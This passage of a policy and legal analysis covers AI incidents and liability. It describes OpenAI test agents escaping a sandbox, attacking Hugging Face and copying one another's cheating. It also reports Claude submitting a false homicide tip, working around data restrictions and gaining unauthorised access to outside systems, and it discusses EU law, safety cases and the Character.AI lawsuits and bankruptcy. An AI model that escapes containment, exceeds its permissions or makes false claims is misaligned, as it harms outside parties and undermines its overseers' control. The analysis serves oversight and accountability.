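OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. It believes the unauthorised communication occurred because agents continued to work together on tasks they were meant to do alone.

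This is a serious problem for firms that test agents one at a time. Suppose only one agent in a hundred cheats when it works alone. In a group of 250 agents that act independently at first, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will cheat, and the others may then copy it. A firm could truthfully report the 1% rate and still sell a system in which cheating is common.

The attack was a single incident, with an unusually persistent model and some tasks that were probably impossible, so it does not show how often groups of agents will cause real damage. Many products use only one agent, and testing that agent alone may be enough. But a firm that plans to run hundreds of agents together should test them that way, with monitoring in place first, because the test itself can cause harm, as happened with ExploitGym.

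### Claude on live websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several cases in which Claude had acted improperly on real websites, such as by submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

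On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous October, sent police a false murder tip. The model was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

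The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so the safeguard that worked belonged to a third party. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic was the only party that could have prevented this. It chose live pages, wrote the instructions and had the record of what the model did. The exercise was to make up example tasks, so it could have used copies of websites or blocked all form submissions. An agent meant for the open web does need testing on live sites at some point, because copies don't behave quite like the originals.

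Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is also changing its training to make Claude less likely to work around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

#### Earlier incidents and a missed case

The October disclosure followed more serious ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that accompany released versions.

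A handoff can therefore happen within the testing stage. When one firm builds the test environment and another supplies the model, each may assume that the other has checked the connection.

Detection was slow here too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic had the evidence for seven months, but records are of little use as a safeguard if nobody reads them until something else goes wrong.

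By August, Anthropic had also built a real-time classifier, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It blocks a model and alerts a person if the model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier suits the four hacking cases better than the false tip, because in the false tip case Anthropic had deliberately given Haiku 4.5 web access.

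### What EU law covers before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, though other EU law still applies. The exclusion lets researchers experiment without completing the paperwork for a finished product, and it is reasonable as long as an unreleased model affects nobody outside the laboratory.

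The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. If the system is high-risk under Annex III, the trial must meet the conditions in Article 60, which include a test plan that the authorities have approved, participants' informed consent, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's output.

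Neither case fits these rules well. OpenAI intended ExploitGym to run in a simulated environment, and it would be odd to call it a real-world trial just because the agents escaped it. Anthropic's test ran on live websites with a model already on sale, so a firm running the same test in Europe would struggle to rely on the exclusion. But inventing tasks for random web pages isn't a high-risk use, so the firm would have few duties under the Act even without the exclusion.

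The Code of Practice applies earlier, because its signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to carry out lighter evaluations along the way. However, the duties behind the Code apply to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it.

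However, the European Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle, starting from the main pre-training run. An internal model that shares that run with a released one might therefore fall under the same duties, though a model trained separately and kept in-house probably would not, however capable it was.

### Safety cases and the decision to deploy

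A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included it in their safety frameworks.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In industries such as aerospace, engineers start the safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy. One influential framework, by Clymer and co-authors, explicitly concentrates on deployment decisions.

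Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. They acknowledge that some work on AI safety cases mentions earlier stages, but find little detail in it.

The Hugging Face attack makes their criticism more pressing. No deployment decision was planned for OpenAI's research model, so a developer that wrote safety cases only for deployment would not have written one for it. In a safety case for the evaluation itself, the developer would have had to explain what the agents could reach, who was watching them, who could stop the run and which outsiders might be harmed if the sandbox failed.

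Writing a full safety case for every experiment would be impractical, because laboratories run many and most are harmless. It would be more sensible to require one only above a threshold based on the model's capability and its access to tools. OpenAI already uses such a threshold to decide which runs need monitoring. A safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what the firm had already decided. On 27 June, a safety case would have helped only if it had specified when the staff on call should stop.

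### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by building AI without safeguards and alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result. The state's theory does not depend on whether OpenAI had released the model, a distinction that limits the EU rules.

In negligence law, harm is usually foreseeable if the defendant could have foreseen harm of that general kind, even if not exactly how it would happen. OpenAI's timeline helps the state show foreseeability. Staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, and by 5 July they knew that agents in this evaluation had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days later.

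OpenAI's August account, written before the suit, contains the outline of a defence. It describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI can also point out that it fixed the problems it found on 5 July before resuming testing.

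The defence is stronger for the first escape than for the later ones. Nobody could have listed the unknown weaknesses in advance, but after 5 July OpenAI had good reason to expect the agents to look for more. The state may find it harder to prove that OpenAI had reason to expect an attack on a particular outside company.

The false murder tip did little damage, but a similar claim about it would be much easier to argue, because a model that carries out tasks on random web pages will eventually come to a form.

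## Character.AI and liability across the handoff

A firm is liable when the law requires it to compensate someone for harm. A court can find a firm liable after the harm occurs, even if no framework gave the firm a task at the stage where the harm arose. Liability could therefore in principle cover harms missed by safeguards that are tied to particular stages. A test of this came in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

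### What Garcia alleged

The facts below come from Garcia's complaint, as summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The court had to assume they were true at that stage of the case, and no trial tested them.

Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had also warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies, which launched its app about a year later. Google's refusal worked as a pre-release safeguard within Google, but it did not apply to the new company.

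The app's characters stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted they were real people. The app was rated suitable for children 12 and over until August 2024. Sewell began using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually. He also talked to one presented as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He withdrew to his bedroom, quit the basketball team, and wrote that he could not go a day without one of the characters. In their last exchange, in February 2024, the character encouraged him to "come home" to it.

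Sewell's parents had noticed he was getting worse and taken him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. His parents could not see what he was reading every night. Character Technologies ran the service that produced those conversations and could have changed it.

### Whether the app is a product, and whether its output is speech

Most US states, including Florida, have strict product liability, which means the maker of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if it took reasonable care. Character Technologies argued that this rule could not apply because its app was a service.

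In May 2025 the Florida court held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design. She complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters behave like people. Some of her other complaints concerned what the characters said, and courts don't usually treat ideas, words or images as products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, places the ruling in a wider trend that began with lawsuits over social media.

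The distinction between design and expression works well for a missing age check but is harder to apply to emergent behaviour. If training on user ratings taught a model to agree with people in despair, the model's words would be what harmed them. The claimant would call the training a design choice, while the defendant would argue that the words it produced were expression.

All the defendants also relied on the First Amendment. The court accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but the company still had to show that a chatbot's output was speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. The judge said the company had not explained how the two were alike. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that it was unclear who was expressing anything when a language model strung words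 together. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, which left the defence open for later in the case.

The negligence claim also survived. Custody is the usual basis for a duty to prevent a suicide, and Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of her son. But Florida law also recognises a duty when someone creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. The court found that releasing the app could meet this test, without relying on an AI statute or a list of lifecycle stages.

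*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the ruling and suggests that the sad facts and the new technology confused the judge. The speech question deserves a fuller answer than it received. If developers were liable whenever a chatbot's words upset someone, they would block a lot of harmless conversation.

### Google as a component maker

Garcia's first theory against Google applied a rule from ordinary manufacturing. A firm that supplies a part can be liable for the finished product if the part itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the firm takes a substantial role in building the part into the product and this makes the product defective.

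The Florida court held that Google would not be a supplier merely because the app used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have run without the specialised chips Google provided through its cloud service. The court held that these allegations, if true, were enough to make Google a supplier. It contrasted them with an earlier case in which a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker did not count as a substantial role.

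Her second theory was that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. This theory requires actual knowledge, so a firm that merely should have known is not liable. The evidence of knowledge was Google's internal research on the dangers of its models. Ordinary business services available to everyone don't count as substantial help, but Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

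A developer that sells the same model access to thousands of firms would therefore be harder to sue on these grounds than Google was. OpenAI's relationship with the maker of the Kumma teddy bear looks more like routine supply, although a claimant could still argue that the model was defective. The aiding theory also gives developers a reason to avoid safety research, because studying a model's dangers creates evidence against them. Negligence law partly corrects for this, since a developer that avoids the research may still be liable for dangers it should have found.

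No court decided whether these theories were right. In January 2026 the parties reached a "mediated settlement in principle" covering suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). Google and both founders were parties to the agreement in Garcia's case, and the defendants also settled four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed her case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Jones dates the final settlement and dismissal to October 2026 (*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, 2026). The May 2025 ruling may persuade other judges but does not bind them.

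### Rules for deployers, vendors and manufacturers

Other cases and statutes give clearer answers about particular parties in the chain.

#### The deployer answers for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page on the website correctly stated that he couldn't. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to trust one page more than another.

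Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. A customer deals with the airline and has no way of knowing who supplied the software. If a supplier was at fault, the airline can make a claim against the supplier under their contract.

#### A vendor can be its customers' agent

More than 100 employers that used Workday's recruitment software rejected Derek Mobley. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the claim in *Mobley v. Workday* proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The employers had allegedly handed over to its software the traditional job of rejecting candidates. The theory would not cover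 a firm that only sold them a spreadsheet.

In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated, which Workday denies. The agency theory is still important because one vendor's fault can affect applicants to thousands of employers, each of which would see only the effect on its own applicants. But the theory applies only under laws that cover agents and only to vendors that take over a decision, and a study companion that chats with pupils does not take over any decision from the school.

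#### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. EU countries must write the Directive into national law by the same date, and people will sue under those laws.

The new rules define software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on the developer's servers. This settles the question that the Florida court had to answer in two parts. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. The injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

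Suppose a pupil suffers a psychological injury from the study companion, which firm B built on firm A's model for school C.

| Source of the defect | Who can be liable |
|---|---|
| The model as A supplied it | B, as manufacturer, and A, as maker of a defective component that B chose to build in |
| A later update to the model, with B's consent | A and B; neither can escape by showing that its product was safe when first sold |
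| B's design or its instructions to A | B; A has a defence if these caused the fault in its component |
| A substantial modification by another firm, without B's consent | That firm, once it supplies the changed product |

The second row matters most for emergent behaviour. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The Directive removes that defence when the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from a failure to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release.

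The Directive also has no compute threshold like the one-third criterion for general-purpose models, so training a model on a few thousand more examples could count as a substantial modification. Unless product-safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard.

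School C doesn't appear in the table because a deployer that only uses a product is not liable under the Directive, though it may be liable for negligence under national law. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The Directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. Diagnosed depression could qualify, but a pupil's habit of opening the app before reading the question would not.

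#### California's two statutes

SB 243 and AB 316 have been in force since 1 January 2026. SB 243 applies to operators, meaning those who make a companion chatbot platform available to people in California, usually the product builder. As enacted, the statute requires an operator to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to maintain and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and it must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging sexual conduct.

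People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum makes it worth suing over harms that are too small or vague to assign a dollar value. But the duties are narrow. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a ban on reward tactics that encourage compulsive use, and the 2025 text does not forbid messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, which researchers found in companion apps.

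AB 316 covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. These defendants can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is close to what Air Canada argued. The rule could be useful in California's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. However, AB 316 still allows other defences, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a firm can still argue that the next firm in the chain was at fault.

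### What contracts can shift

Firms that build a product together can decide by contract which of them bears the cost. They mainly use indemnities, in which one firm promises to cover another's losses. A model developer might cover copyright claims over the model's output, while the product builder covers claims from its own customers. Contracts can also cap what one firm owes another and require either firm to carry insurance. A builder that breaches the developer's usage terms can lose its indemnity as well as its access to the model.

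These terms do not bind an injured person who never agreed to them. Suppose a court holds A and B jointly liable to a pupil's family for €1 million under the EU Directive. The family can collect the whole sum from A, even if B has agreed to indemnify A. A can then recover the money from B. Article 15 also prevents firms from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to injured people under the Directive.

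The Directive gives firms more freedom in their agreements with each other. A manufacturer can agree in advance not to reclaim its losses from a small company that supplied a software component. This protects small suppliers without reducing what the injured person receives.

Contracts with users are different, because users do accept terms of service. In the United States these terms often limit damages and require arbitration, a private procedure without a jury. A mother from Texas told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to hold her son to terms he supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Minors can often cancel their contracts, but a family has to win that argument before a court will consider whether the app did harm.

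If A's usage terms forbade products for children and B sold one anyway, A could also argue that it had not foreseen the use. The argument would be weaker if A had seen B's marketing or had never asked what B was making.

### When the firm nearest the user cannot pay

An indemnity protects its holder only if the firm that gave it can pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company called its business unsustainable even without its legal problems. It was losing $8–9 million a month as of August, according to court papers cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for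 Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC will buy its app, brand and AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

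Together, the two cash payments would cover about five months of losses at the August rate. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with injury claims usually have to wait behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy case. They also can't expect much from the buyer, because the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This rule exists because buyers would pay less for a business with unknown lawsuits attached, or wouldn't bid, which would leave less for creditors. But it also means the app can keep running on the same models while the people it has already harmed share what remains of the old company.

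In August 2024 Google obtained a licence to Character Technologies' model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the company's founders. Garcia's complaint alleged that this left behind "a shell of a company". If so, most of the company's value had moved upstream to Google, while the duty to compensate users stayed with Character Technologies.

That is why her component theory mattered so much. But even if she had won against Google, she might not have recovered the full damages, because Florida largely abolished joint liability in 2006 and each defendant normally pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury had awarded $10 million and put 20% of the blame on Google, Google would have owed $2 million, and recovering the other $8 million would have depended on whether Character Technologies could pay. Under the EU Directive, a solvent developer that is liable for the same damage has to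 cover the whole sum. The Directive also lets governments use compensation schemes for people who can't recover anything because the liable firms are insolvent, but it doesn't require such schemes or make AI firms carry insurance.

To save money, the company had also stopped developing its own foundation models and begun adapting open-weight ones, its chief executive told the court. A person harmed by the newer version would have to look to the upstream developer, which may have only published the model's weights. Under the Florida court's test, publishing weights alone would not count as taking a substantial part in building the app.

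#### The sale as another handoff

Responsibility for current users also has to pass to the buyer. In October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale must address (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). They set nine conditions, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard "as-is" sale contract offered to bidders. The winning bidder had existed for only a day when its opening bid emerged (Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026)). The company says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety standards, but the new firm has no record by which to judge that promise.

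The buyer will receive users' chat histories, except those of under-18s. The exclusion protects children's privacy, but families may need those conversations as evidence for a later claim, so someone has to preserve them securely. The exclusion also doesn't settle what happens to models trained on such conversations. Jones notes that the states have asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale. The states cite earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data.

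### Whether liability can fill the gaps

Legislators who tie a duty to one lifecycle stage have to anticipate the harm and choose a party to look for it. Negligence law instead requires reasonable care against foreseeable harm, whether the harm appears in training, at a handoff or after six months of use. A firm that expects to pay for such harm has a reason to look for it, even if its contract gives the job to someone else. Lawsuits can also force firms to disclose conversations and internal research that no framework makes them share. After several families sued and regulators began to press it, Character.AI responded by stopping under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025.

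But that was more than a year after Garcia's complaint and 21 months after her son's death. Her case took two years to end. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and more than two years later the court was still deciding who could join his suit. A developer may replace its model several times before a court rules on the first one. Settlements come sooner, but other firms usually learn little from them about what went wrong or what precaution would have been reasonable.

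The threat of liability is also weaker for a firm that has little to lose. A start-up that is running out of money may rationally spend what it has left on attracting users instead of on preventing an injury it could never pay for. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to know how the firm monitors its product before setting a premium.

Causation is a harder problem, and insurance won't solve it. Sewell's therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and the defendants could have argued at trial that these conditions, or something else in his life, caused his death. A statistical link between heavy use and distress would not show which came first. Slow and widespread harms are even less likely to reach a court, because no parent will hire a lawyer over a child who has stopped attempting maths problems alone, even if the same thing is happening in a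 thousand schools.

Claimants also have to prove a defect using evidence that the firms hold. Under the EU Directive, courts can order disclosure and presume a defect if the defendant refuses. They must also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. This second presumption will help claimants against makers of high-risk systems once the AI Act's requirements apply, but it will rarely help someone harmed by a companion chatbot, because the Act imposes so few requirements on the chatbot's maker.
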